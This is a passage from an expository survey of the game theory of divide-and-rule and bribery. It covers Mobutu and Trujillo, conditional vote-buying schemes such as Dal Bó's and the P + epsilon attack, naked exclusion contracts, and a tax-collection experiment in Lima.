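Mobutu kept the elite insecure by constantly handing out and withdrawing offices. In the ruling party's first decade, its Political Bureau changed a dozen times, and 29 of the regime's 212 leading figures went straight from their posts to prison. But disgrace was often temporary. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, an opponent in the 1960s, became foreign minister in the 1970s, was sentenced to death for treason in 1977, and was prime minister two years later. By 1981 he was in exile, where he became known for a book on the regime, and by 1985 he was back in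 favour as ambassador to the United States.

The Congo had most of the features that help a kleptocrat in the model. It was poor, held about 15 per cent of the world's copper deposits and received a lot of foreign aid. It had some 200 ethnic groups, whom Mobutu could reward or punish separately, and no class strong enough to stand up to him. The political scientist Winsome Leslie found that Mobutu attempted reforms only when conditions in the country threatened the inflow of foreign money. This suggests the money mattered to the regime's survival, though it doesn't show that Mobutu needed it to bribe challengers.

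The model fits Mobutu's use of the money less closely. In the basic model, no group mounts a challenge, so the ruler never bribes or punishes anyone, whereas Mobutu did both all the time. He also gave the money mostly to politicians and officers, not to whole groups of producers, and an official who fears dismissal may stay loyal for reasons unrelated to what farmers or miners would do. Mobutu kept the army weak because he was unsure of its loyalty, and he relied on Belgian and French forces when he needed effective troops. Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as a reason why he didn't rule by repression alone, but the model leaves out foreign soldiers.

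Rafael Trujillo, who controlled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, used similar methods. Members of Congress had to sign resignations on taking office, which Trujillo could use at any time. Between 1942 and 1947, there were 32 resignations from the 19-member Senate and 139 from the 42-member House. Peasants who wanted land needed a certificate of good conduct from the local authority. By the end of his rule, the Trujillo family's fortune roughly equalled the country's annual output, and about 60 per cent of the labour force worked for Trujillo's firms or for the state.

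Trujillo's regime had less in common with the model than Mobutu's did. The Dominican Republic had no great mineral wealth, and aid played little part. Its population was not divided along ethnic lines as the Congo's was, and its economy seems to have grown. According to the historian Richard Turits, many peasants supported Trujillo because they received land. Trujillo also had many opponents tortured and murdered.

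Acemoglu and colleagues argue that two other conditions did apply. The old landowning elite had fled during the Haitian occupation of 1822 to 1844 and never returned, so no strong group could restrain Trujillo. And the country was very poor in 1930, which made support cheap to buy. The first condition agrees with the result on inequality. The second is harder to reconcile with the model, in which poverty helps because it makes a ruler's outside resources go further, and Trujillo had few. His control over jobs, loans and land may be a better explanation, because he could withhold them from anyone who lacked another way to make a living.

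Two long-lived kleptocracies can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it works. Measuring its success rate would also require studying rulers who tried to divide their opponents but lost power.

### When division makes a ruler poorer

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the groups never fight each other, so dividing them doesn't reduce what they produce. In Kenkel's *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* (2023), it does, because people split their labour between producing goods, resisting the ruler and fighting other factions over what is left after tax. Kenkel concludes that a more divided population benefits only a ruler who relies mainly on natural resources or similar income, and leaves one who relies on the subjects' labour worse off.

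The online appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* includes a version simple enough to calculate. Suppose society has one unit of labour in total, each unit spent on production yields one unit of goods, and resistance by all of society would stop the ruler from collecting anything. The table compares two factions with four.

| | Two factions | Four factions |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the ruler lives on labour | 1/2 | 1/4 |
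| Tax rate | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Ruler's take from labour | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Share of mineral income kept by a ruler who lives on minerals | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With more factions, each expects a smaller share of the common output, so people put more effort into fighting over it and less into producing it. They also have less reason to resist the ruler, who can therefore set a higher tax. But output falls so much that the ruler still collects less. Mineral revenue doesn't fall when people produce less, so a ruler who relies on it benefits from the weaker resistance without losing income.

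If the ruler has income from both labour and minerals, division lowers revenue at first, then raises it once there are enough factions. The larger the mineral income, the fewer factions this takes. Kenkel also lets the labour-financed ruler tax two equal factions at different rates, and finds that this does not raise revenue. The more heavily taxed faction produces less and puts more effort into seizing the other's goods, which discourages the other from producing too.

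This contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues less than it seems to. Their ruler gains because he can make one group a better offer than another, while Kenkel's ruler loses because the factions fight. A ruler who lives on taxes would like subjects who are easy to tell apart but at peace with one another. Division may also help a ruler gain power. In another part of the appendix, an outsider who tries to conquer the society is more likely to succeed when it has more factions. And a ruler who takes over a divided society may profit from setting its groups against each other, even if a united society would have been more lucrative. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva drew attention to this distinction in an early version of Kenkel's paper.

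In De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas's *Beyond Divide and Rule*, weak rulers have reason to let ethnic groups slide into civil war, even though this reduces production and the tax base. The loss matters less to a ruler with income from natural resources. In *Divide and Rule* (2014), Alder and Wang propose that political elites start conflicts to destroy trust between groups and so keep power. If so, a ruler may be giving up revenue today to face a less united opposition later.

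### Open favouritism

Acemoglu and colleagues look for policies under which the ruler could buy off either group after a challenge, which leaves out a simpler arrangement. If the ruler permanently exempts B from tax and adds a token payment, B is slightly better off than under democracy. B then has no reason to propose removing the ruler, or to agree if A proposes it. The ruler can tax A at 50 per cent and collect 0.25 per period, however patient the groups are. In the example, this is less than the 0.30 that an equal tax would bring in at a discount factor of 0.6, but far more than the 0.05 it would bring in at 0.9. A ruler with patient subjects may therefore openly favour one group instead of taxing both equally.

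Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020), in *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts*, develop a similar idea for many groups. In their model, groups decide in turn whether to resist, and resistance is more likely to succeed when stronger groups take part. The ruler ranks the groups and gives the favourite a tax so low that it would not resist even if all the others did. The second group knows that the favourite will stay out, so the ruler can charge it more. Each lower-ranked group can count on fewer allies, and the last one pays the most it would accept before resisting alone. As in the case of unequal productivity, stronger groups get better terms.

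The ranking gives groups a new reason to fight each other. When two groups are almost equally strong, a small gain in strength can move one above the other and sharply cut its taxes. The ruler may therefore unintentionally cause the kind of infighting that reduces revenue in Kenkel's model.

Camboni and Porcellacchia also consider groups that form a partnership and may stand by each other whatever the ruler offers them. If this solidarity is unlikely, the ruler still treats them separately and deals with the occasional revolt. If it is likely enough, the ruler bargains with them as a single bloc. The partners then pay less, partly at the expense of the groups they left out.

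## Conditional bribes that buy a majority for almost nothing

The kleptocrat needed something to offer a group, such as another group's output or foreign aid, but a briber who wants a favour from a committee or parliament may need hardly anything, because a bribe can depend on how the other members vote. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004, final version 2007) illustrates this with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer offers a very low price for the land and plans to build a huge number of houses on it. The sale goes through if at least two neighbours vote for it.

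Suppose each neighbour would lose 6 from the sale. Before the vote, the developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus 6 if that vote is pivotal. The table gives one neighbour's payoffs.

| How the other two vote | Voting no | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −6 + 6 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Both yes | −6 | −6 + 0.01 = −5.99 |

Voting yes is worth a penny more in every row, so it is the dominant strategy, and all three vote yes. Nobody is then pivotal, so the developer owes none of the larger sums and pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 18. The promise of 6, like the kleptocrat's counteroffer, works without being carried out.

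A single owner who stood to lose 6 would not sell for less than 6. The committee is cheaper to bribe because no member controls the outcome alone, and each yes vote makes it more likely that the others will suffer the loss.

Talking could be enough in the stag hunt, but it doesn't help the neighbours, because the developer's bribes turn the vote into a prisoners' dilemma with three players. The neighbours can all promise to vote no, but each gains a penny by breaking the promise, whether or not the others keep theirs. The developer can make the offers in secret, since a neighbour with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know what the others will do.

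The sale goes through however little the developer gains. If the land is worth only 1 to the developer, the four people together are worse off by 17. Majority votes can also be wasteful without bribery, when a majority gains a little and a minority loses a lot, but here every voter opposes the sale.

The scheme works in a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity, and the developer does not have to approach every member. In a committee of nine, where five votes are enough, promises to six members produce six yes votes, none of them pivotal. The same kind of bribery can produce a narrow, large or unanimous majority, so the margin of a vote does not show whether members were bribed.

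### What the developer needs

This scheme works only if the developer can make payments depend on everyone's vote. If the developer can pay a neighbour only for their own vote, the bribe has to cover the loss of 6 in case the vote is pivotal, and the developer owes it even if the vote is not. Making yes the dominant strategy for two neighbours then costs just over 12, which compensates both in full and leaves the third with a loss of 6. The price is the same under a secret ballot, where the developer can make payments depend only on the result. The sale is still inefficient if the developer gains more than 12 but less than 18.

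For the price to stay at three pennies, the neighbours must also care only about the outcome, not their own vote. If voting yes would give each of them a bad conscience that takes 1 to offset, the developer has to pay each slightly more than 1, or just over 3 in total. This is still far below the damage, because the developer compensates them for the bad conscience but not for the lost green space. Buying only two neighbours and compensating them for both becomes cheaper only if offsetting the bad conscience takes more than 12 per neighbour.

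Legislators suffer a personal loss of this kind when their constituents punish them for voting the wrong way. Dal Bó warns that a government may be able to overcome this obstacle by making the conditional promises to whole constituencies. If a district would receive public money for its representative's pivotal vote, its residents have less reason to punish that vote.

The bribe works only if the neighbours cannot bind each other. Before the developer arrived, they could otherwise sign a contract requiring anyone who votes yes to pay those who vote no. The developer would have to cover this penalty as well as the bribe, and a high enough penalty could prevent the sale or give the neighbours most of the developer's gain. The neighbours would need enough money to pay the penalties and someone to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties can play this role.

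Finally, the neighbours must believe that the developer could and would pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, both would be pivotal, and the developer would owe them 12 and two pennies. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) considers voters who ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the briber stands to gain. Even with such voters, a developer whose gain exceeds 12 can win the vote for almost nothing. Unlike most buyers, the developer therefore saves money by appearing rich or eager.

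This condition also limits the inefficiency. A developer who gains only 1 from the land succeeds only if the neighbours believe he or she would honour a debt of 12. They might believe a wealthy developer who expects to deal with many more committees and so has a reputation to protect.

### When only the voters know their losses

In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (2024), the briber can pay members only for their own votes, and nobody knows how much anyone else would lose. In their main example, three members vote by majority, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The briber wants to be certain that the proposal passes, even if the members settle on the equilibrium in which it is most likely to fail.

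If the briber approaches only two members, each needs a bribe of 1, because a member with the highest possible loss may be pivotal. That costs 2. Approaching all three is cheaper. Suppose that members accept the bribe *b* if their loss is below some cutoff *v*. Each of the other two then votes yes with probability *v*, so the chance that exactly one of them does, which would make the third member pivotal, is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* must be indifferent, so

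*b* = *v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*)

The right side reaches its maximum of 8/27, or about 0.296, when *v* is 2/3. If the bribe is higher than that, no cutoff satisfies the equation and everyone votes yes. Guaranteeing passage therefore costs slightly more than 8/9 in total.

For example, if the bribe is 0.3, members with losses below 0.3 accept it even if they are sure to be pivotal. Everyone therefore knows that each of the others will vote yes with a probability of at least 30 per cent, so nobody's chance of being pivotal can exceed 70 per cent. Members with losses of up to 0.43 then accept as well, which lowers the maximum chance of being pivotal to 57 per cent. The same reasoning repeats until even a member with a loss of 1 accepts.

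In a committee of three, bribing the third member lowers the price of the other two because each vote is less likely to matter. The fall from 2 to 8/9 overstates the saving, since the price of 2 covers the highest possible losses. If losses were spread evenly between 0 and 12, averaging 6 as in the developer's case, the price would be about 10.7, compared with 12 if everyone were known to lose exactly 6. With known losses, one member could accept a small bribe while the other two refused, each knowing that their vote was pivotal.

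Larger committees are much cheaper to bribe per member. According to Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula, bribing a committee of 101 members with losses between 0 and 1 costs only about 4 in total, although the members would lose about 50 between them.

These offers have to be public, unlike Dal Bó's. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that secret offers to three members would again cost 2. Members would suspect that the briber had approached only two of them, in which case each bribed vote would be pivotal.

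The 2019 version applies the model to the American trade union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to bribe jurors during a trial in 1962. According to Ed Partin, a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible through intermediaries. One bribe was only a promise to support a promotion. Hoffa kept making offers even after a juror had reported one. His persistence may have helped convince jurors that others had already sold their votes.

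The case fits the model only loosely. The 1962 trial ended with a hung jury, as Justice Stewart noted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). Federal juries must be unanimous, so one holdout was enough to hang the jury, and Hoffa may have approached many jurors to be sure of getting one. Partin's testimony also shows what Hoffa attempted but doesn't establish why the jurors voted as they did. In 1964 Hoffa and three others were convicted of trying to bribe the jurors.

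### Legislators who expect each other to sell

In *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) explain low bribes without relying on conditional payments or private losses. Many voters do not know how their own representative voted, so they punish the whole legislature or party for a bad law, including legislators who voted against it.

In their example, a lobbyist wants a five-member legislature to pass a law that is worth 14 to the lobbyist. If it passes, each legislator loses 10, however they voted. If it fails, those who voted for it lose 5. When legislators expect each other to refuse, three votes cost 15, more than the lobbyist will pay. But when they expect each other to accept, each expects to lose the 10 anyway and will vote yes for next to nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria. A dictator who bore the total loss of 50 alone would not sell the law for 14.

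Whether the lobbyist's bribes work depends on what the legislators expect, whereas the developer's bribes work whatever the neighbours expect. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that such a lobbyist should spend money on influencing expectations. The legislators can protect themselves by talking to each other, because once they have convinced each other that the law will fail, none of them gains by accepting a tiny bribe.

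If the law is worth 80 to the lobbyist, the lobbyist can afford to pay 15, so the legislators cannot stop it. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that the law may pass for almost nothing, since legislators who are sure it will pass have no reason to hold out for more. If the legislators agree to turn down very small bribes, the lobbyist has to pay them the 15, which is less than a third of what they lose from the law.

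The same reasoning applies to a dictator whose generals would all like to see him go. If they expect him to survive and cannot easily communicate, each knows that a general who acted alone would lose his privileged position, or even be killed, without removing the dictator. Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggest that ruling parties in undemocratic countries benefit when people expect them to win a huge majority, because citizens who think their vote cannot change the result will sell it for a small favour.

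### The P + epsilon attack

Some systems based on blockchains, which are digital records that many computers maintain jointly, use votes to establish facts about the outside world. Participants who vote with the majority receive a reward *P*, and the others receive nothing, so anyone who expects the others to vote truthfully has a reason to do the same. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin 2015) describes a way to corrupt such a vote and credits it to Andrew Miller.

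The attacker promises *P*, the reward for voting with the winning side, plus a small amount ε to everyone who votes for a false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Suppose *P* is 10 and ε is 1. If the true answer wins, a true vote earns 10 and a false one earns 11. If the false answer wins, a true vote earns nothing and a false one earns 10. Voting for the false answer is better in both cases, so the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

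This is essentially the developer's trick, because the bribe would be due only in a situation that it prevents. But Buterin's voters lose by being in the minority, while the neighbours lose from the decision itself. If a false result also made the voters' coins worth less, a pivotal voter would prefer the true result, and the attacker would also have to offer Dal Bó's compensation for pivotal votes.

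In theory, the voters could make the attacker pay by casting 51 votes for the truth and 50 against. The truth would win, the attacker would owe 550, and nobody could gain by switching sides. But the voters would have to agree on who takes the smaller reward, and one mistake could let the attacker win. Buterin argues that if they try to reach such a split by voting at random, each does better by always choosing the false answer. A more practical defence is to require deposits, which the minority forfeits when the vote is close. The attacker then has to promise more than the deposit.

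Attackers may be able to make believable promises more easily than the developer can. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) describes blockchain programs that hold a bribe in escrow and release it automatically when its conditions are met. A system with many small participants can still be vulnerable to bribery. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) finds that small miners, who help run some blockchains, can be cheap to bribe because each barely affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

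It is unclear whether anyone has carried out a P + epsilon attack. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) calls it theoretical, but attempts may have gone unreported. Buterin noted in 2015 that Bitcoin's method of reaching agreement had survived despite a similar weakness, and thought some participants might be altruistic enough to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

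Simple vote buying is less hypothetical, since *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on online organisations that make decisions by vote, describes an existing service for it. An attacker with enough votes doesn't need to bribe anyone. *Accord* (2026) reports that in March 2025 a single participant changed the outcome of a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket. The participant held about 25 per cent of the votes in UMA, the system that settled the dispute over the market.

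### What the price of a favour shows

Political favours often seem to cost far less than they are worth, a puzzle called the Tullock paradox after Gordon Tullock. Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman, helped save a large Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times their political spending. Such ratios overstate the return if they count the full value of a government contract instead of the profit on it.

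Rasmusen and Ramseyer list several explanations that other scholars have proposed for small bribes. Lobbyists may fail to get the law they pay for, a later legislature may repeal it, and a campaign contribution may buy only a conversation. Lobbyists also often pay politicians who already agree with them. These explanations account for bribes that are small compared with the briber's gain. The models of Dal Bó and of Rasmusen and Ramseyer make the more surprising prediction that legislators accept bribes smaller than their own losses from granting the favour. Testing this requires an estimate of those losses, which few records provide.

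A Georgia land scandal of the 1790s comes closer to such a test. Legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, and all but two of those involved lost their jobs. The legislators may have sold their votes for less than their seats were worth, or they may not have foreseen the voters' anger. Biaggi's holidays are weaker evidence, because a favour that one congressman can arrange does not require a majority.

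Some bribes are large. By one estimate, members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party received $2.5 billion between 1966 and 1975. Rasmusen and Ramseyer attribute this to disciplined factions that could bargain for their members. The bribes taken by the American judge Manton are harder to explain. In the 1930s, he obtained a $250,000 loan from a lawyer whose firm was defending $10 million in bonuses before his court. Manton sat on a panel of three judges, and some of the cases in which he took bribes were decided unanimously, so litigants may have paid large sums for votes that were not pivotal.

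Rasmusen and Ramseyer predict that bribes will be smaller in legislatures with more members and larger where voters are better informed. Comparing many legislatures would test this better than a collection of scandals. Dal Bó's scheme is harder to detect, because a briber who used it successfully would pay only a few pennies and the vote would look like honest agreement. Investigators would need evidence of the promises, such as testimony from a neighbour whom the developer had offered 6 for a pivotal vote.

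## Approaching opponents one at a time

The developer paid only three pennies because the promises depended on how everyone voted. A ruler who can reward each group only for its own conduct can sometimes pay just as little by making the offers one after another.

### Working backwards through three groups

Suppose a ruler survives only if at least two of three groups, A, B and C, sign a promise to stay passive. If the ruler falls, each group gains 6, whether or not it signed. The ruler approaches A, then B, then C, and makes each a single offer. Everyone can see who has signed, and no group can withdraw its signature, perhaps because signing means handing over weapons.

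We can work out what A should accept by starting with C. If A and B have both signed or both refused, C's signature cannot change whether the ruler survives, so it is worth nothing. If only one of them has signed, C decides whether the ruler survives and will not sign for less than 6.

B can foresee this. If A has signed, B cannot bring the ruler down by refusing, because the ruler would then pay C, so B signs for a penny. If A has refused, the ruler needs both B and C and must pay each of them 6.

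A's price depends on whether the ruler would pay this 12 if A refused. If staying in power is worth more than 12 to the ruler, A's refusal would only send the money to B and C. So A signs for a penny, B does the same, and the ruler doesn't need C. If power is worth between 6 and 12, A can topple the ruler by refusing, so the ruler has to pay A 6 but still gets B for a penny. If power is worth less than 6, the ruler falls.

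| Who decides, and when | Price if power is worth 20 | Price if power is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | a penny | 6 |
| B, after A has signed | a penny | a penny |
| B, after A has refused | 6 | 6, but the ruler gives up |
| C, after only one of the others has signed | 6 | 6 |

The more the ruler has to lose, the less the groups can charge. If the ruler made all the offers at once, guaranteeing two signatures would cost 12, the same as when the developer could pay neighbours only for their own votes.

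The arrangement can fail in two ways, however. A gives up only a penny by refusing, but its refusal costs the ruler 12, which goes to B and C. They therefore have reason to pay A to refuse, provided A can trust them to share the money. The arrangement also depends on A believing that the ruler would spend the 12. If A thinks there is an even chance that power is worth less than 12 to the ruler, refusing is worth 3 to A on average, so a penny is not enough to buy its support.

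### Contracts that shut out a rival

This reasoning comes from a dispute about competition law. Some sellers have made customers or suppliers promise not to deal with rivals. The aluminium producer Alcoa, for example, got electricity companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers. Judges treated such contracts as a way to keep competitors out, but the Chicago scholars Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that using them this way could not be profitable. A monopoly costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller could not afford to compensate them for signing.

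Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley showed in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that this holds if a rival would enter the market to serve a single customer, but not if the rival needs many. Suppose there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15 to cover its costs. The monopolist then needs only 86 signatures to keep the rival out. Customers who expect the others to sign lose nothing by signing too, since the rival will stay away regardless. If they expect the others to refuse, they will want full compensation. When the monopolist makes everyone the same small offer at the same time, there is one equilibrium in which they all sign and another in which they all refuse, so the monopolist succeeds only if the customers fail to coordinate against it.

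Rasmusen and colleagues think the monopolist can influence this by making offers that expire before the customers have had time to talk. Customers may also conclude from the offer itself that the others will sign, since the monopolist would have no reason to make an offer it expected to fail. But exclusion is unlikely, they say, if customers can communicate easily.

Expectations matter less when the monopolist makes its offers publicly and one at a time. In another of their examples, the monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers to sign. If the rival stays out, the monopolist earns 10 from each customer, and each customer loses 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the monopolist would earn. But it can afford to compensate 70, which costs 980. It would then gain by paying 14 to each of 20 more, because this costs 280 and secures 300 from the 30 remaining customers.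 The next ten customers therefore cannot prevent exclusion by refusing, so they sign for nothing, and those after them do the same. Even the first 70 sign for nothing once they realise that the monopolist will succeed without any one of them.

In a comment published in 2000, Segal and Whinston corrected parts of this analysis and distinguished two sources of the monopolist's power: the customers' failure to coordinate and the monopolist's ability to offer them different terms. A monopolist that can fully compensate some customers and give the others nothing may not need a coordination failure. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the improvements in a reply, also called *Naked Exclusion*, but stressed that such contracts are normally unprofitable and can profitably exclude a rival only under limited conditions.

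### Unequal offers and shrinking alternatives

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies a general version of the problem, in which one party offers contracts to many others and each contract affects people who did not sign it. How much the ruler has to pay depends on what the groups expect each other to do and on whether the ruler can treat them differently.

Suppose three groups protect each other by staying independent. If all three stay independent, each gets 6. If only two do, each of those two gets 3, and if only one does, it gets nothing. The ruler makes public offers to all three at once, and a group that accepts gives up its independence. The table shows what it costs the ruler to get all three to accept, ignoring very small amounts.

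| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group expects the others to sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ruler must succeed whatever they expect, with unequal offers | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| The ruler must succeed whatever they expect, with equal offers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

With unequal offers, A signs because it could not do better even if the other two stayed independent. B sees A's offer and knows A will sign, so it can hope for 3 at most. C knows it will be alone. If the offers were equal and below 6, all three groups could refuse. Making unequal offers therefore halves what the ruler has to pay here, which is why some of the remedies in a later section ban them.

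In Segal's 1999 model, the party making the offers chooses the equilibrium most favourable to it, so the targets coordinate in the ruler's favour, as in the top row. *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 2003) examines what changes without this power, and without the power to discriminate.

*Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray 2006) also rules out coordination failure, but lets the ruler sign up groups over time. Each signature makes independence less valuable to the groups that remain. Suppose that in the example the ruler gains 4 from each group that signs and makes one offer to A, then one to B, then one to C. If nobody has signed before C's turn, C wants 6, and the ruler doesn't buy it. If one group has signed, C costs 3 and is worth buying. So if A signs, B knows that C will sign too and that refusing would leave B on its own, so B accepts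 a penny. If A refuses, the ruler would have to pay 6 for B and 3 for C to gain 8, and gives up. A can therefore demand 6, which the ruler pays before getting the other two for almost nothing.

Genicot and Ray find the same pattern in general. The ruler starts by making good offers to several groups at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with much worse offers, close to what a group would get if it stood alone. If the ruler can return to groups that have refused, they may be able to hold out for a while. More patient groups can hold out longer, but they all sign eventually, and the delay never makes them nearly as well off as they would be if everyone stayed free.

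### Threatening people in order

An authority that can punish only a few people can also gain from putting them in order. Suppose ten people each owe it 100, and it has the staff to seize the money from only one of them. It offers to let each of them settle for 60 and picks its target at random from those who don't. If nobody settles, each person loses 10 on average, so holding out is better than settling. But if the other nine settle, a lone holdout is certain to lose 100 and does better to settle too. So there are again two equilibria, one in which everyone settles and one in which nobody does.

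*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) shows that publishing a list eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody pays. The person at the top is certain to lose 100 by holding out, so they pay. The next person foresees this and knows the authority will then be free to go after them, so they pay too, and so on down the list. The authority collects from all ten without seizing anything. Even if all ten want to hold out together, an agreement to do so would not protect the person at the top.

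Against a revolt, as in the stag hunt, such a threat works only if the ruler can carry it out during the uprising.

The argument also requires people near the bottom to predict a long chain of other people's decisions. Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments rarely think more than two or three steps ahead. They therefore propose threatening only a few people at a time and moving on to the next few as soon as those have paid, so that nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. Boston's police used a related idea in Operation Ceasefire. They publicly prioritized homicides in the order they occurred, so that no gang wanted to be the first to kill.

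### Late taxpayers in Lima

Kapon and colleagues tested their method in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, between April and September 2021. The sample was 13,432 taxpayers who had missed the first quarter's deadline for property taxes and municipal charges. The district's strongest measure was having money seized from a debtor's bank account, which it could do only about 400 times a month.

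The district kept its usual procedure for a randomly chosen half of the sample. It notified these debtors all at once, sent many a legal writ, and later seized money from some of those who still had not paid. It ranked the other half by how much they owed and how likely they seemed to pay. The top 400, later 600, received a letter announcing seizure by a fixed date, on average six weeks away. The next 400 got a twelve-week deadline and a warning that they could move up at any time. The rest learned only what they owed and that they might move up later. Every week, new people took the places of those who had paid.

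Over five months, the district collected 9.2 per cent more from the ranked half than from the other half. A few large payments can distort such a comparison, so the researchers also estimated a model based on whether people paid, not how much. The estimated gain was 7.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.9 to 10.5. The two halves had almost the same number of seizures, 533 against 531, and the ranked half received only about a third as many writs. The true advantage may be larger, because the new method took less work and its staff spent the time saved helping with the usual procedure.

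However, the district gained by reusing a credible threat, not because people lower on the list foresaw that their turn would come, as they do in the theory. Being in the top group raised the probability of paying in a given week by about 3.6 percentage points. Being in the next group had little effect, and people at the bottom became slightly less likely to pay than under the usual procedure, perhaps because they learned from the letter that they were not a priority.

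Responses to the writs suggest that even the top group was not acting purely on calculation. Under the usual procedure, the district followed up only 31 per cent of unpaid writs with a seizure, but receiving a writ raised payment almost as much as being in the top group did. The gain also depended on timing. Seizures in the experiment came later than planned. When the researchers simulated a strict six-week deadline with about the same number of seizures, the gain fell to 1.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The district eventually adopted a simpler version with two rounds of 500 threats, for which the model predicts a gain of 11.3 per cent.

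The experiment shows that a small capacity to punish is more effective when an authority concentrates it. It is weaker evidence about how to break coalitions, since late taxpayers have no common plan. Earlier surveys suggested that only about a tenth of taxpayers discussed taxes with their neighbours.

### Exclusive contracts in the laboratory

In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had participants play a seller and two buyers. The buyers could keep the market open only if both refused an exclusive contract. The researchers varied whether the seller could offer the buyers different terms and whether the buyers could exchange messages before deciding.

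When the seller had to treat both buyers alike, communication made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous, as one would expect in a stag hunt. When the buyers could communicate but the seller could discriminate, exclusion became more likely again, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) point out in *Naked exclusion in the lab* that discrimination did not raise the exclusion rate when buyers could not communicate. This may be because a seller has little need to divide buyers who already cannot coordinate.

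Landeo and Spier also found more exclusion when a participant chose the offers than when the experimenters fixed the payoffs in advance. Their follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), added a potential rival. Buyers were better at refusing the offers together when the rival could communicate with them. An opposition leader in exile might help divided groups in the same way.

Boone and colleagues tested whether the order of the offers matters, using 198 students in Copenhagen who played the same game twenty times with changing partners. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either accepted, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus the payments. A buyer who could keep the market open by refusing would therefore want at least 335 points to accept. In theory, a seller who approaches the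 buyers in turn always succeeds and pays at most 1 point, because the first buyer knows that the seller can afford to pay the second enough to accept.

Sequential offers did lead to exclusion more often than simultaneous ones, but the sellers had to pay substantial amounts. Boone and colleagues had doubted the prediction that a seller could get a contract for almost nothing, because people often reject very small shares in experiments with the ultimatum game. In that game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other vetoes the split, both get nothing. In the Copenhagen game, a first buyer who turned down 1 point lost only that point but forced the seller to pay the second buyer more than 335. So even mild resentment can force the seller to pay much more for the first signature.

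In an experiment by Smith (2010), which Boone and colleagues summarise, exclusion became more likely when the seller needed fewer buyers to sign.

### What can spoil the sequence

If A, B and C promised each other to refuse, a ruler who values power at 20 would still survive. Once A had refused, the ruler would offer B and C slightly more than 6 each, and both would gain by accepting. But if A and B could bind themselves to decide jointly, they could remove the ruler and gain 12 together, so the ruler would have to pay them 12 instead of two pennies. A ruler who values power at only 10 would fall. Approaching C first wouldn't help, since the ruler would still need a signature from the bloc. However, if the ruler can tempt A with a separate offer, the bloc is no stronger than its members were alone.

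The ruler also has to be the one who sets the terms. Rasmusen and colleagues warn that if customers can bargain, a customer whose signature is crucial could demand all of the monopolist's profit from exclusion.

For sequential offers to help the ruler, the groups must also know who has signed. Rasmusen and colleagues find that if the groups know neither the order of the offers nor what the others have done, sequential offers lead to the same outcome as simultaneous ones. B cannot see that A has signed and conclude that refusing is pointless, so two groups that trust each other to refuse can bring down a ruler who offers very little. A ruler who relies on the sequence therefore has reason to make every signature public.

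Secret terms cause a related problem when the offers are simultaneous. Someone asked to sign for nothing because others have supposedly been paid in full has to take the ruler's word for it. The ruler would save money by paying fewer people than claimed, and anyone who suspects this has reason to refuse. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) shows that a seller's divide-and-conquer strategy fails when buyers cannot see each other's offers. The result requires that a buyer who receives an unexpected offer assumes either that the other offers have not changed or that the seller has changed them to whatever now suits it best.

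The laboratory evidence on secrecy is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues found no significant change in the exclusion rate when they made simultaneous offers secret. In an earlier paper, Boone and colleagues found that discrimination raised the exclusion rate only when the offers were both sequential and secret. This is consistent with the theory of sequential offers, in which the second buyer needs to know whether the first has signed, but not how much the first was paid.

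## When a second buyer competes for the same votes

The developer bought the committee for three pennies when nobody else was bidding. A conservation society that wanted to save the green space could have made the neighbours a better offer. A ruler can face the same problem if a general or a foreign government bids for the ruler's supporters. How much a rival raises the price depends mainly on who can make the last offer and whether the losing bidder still has to pay.

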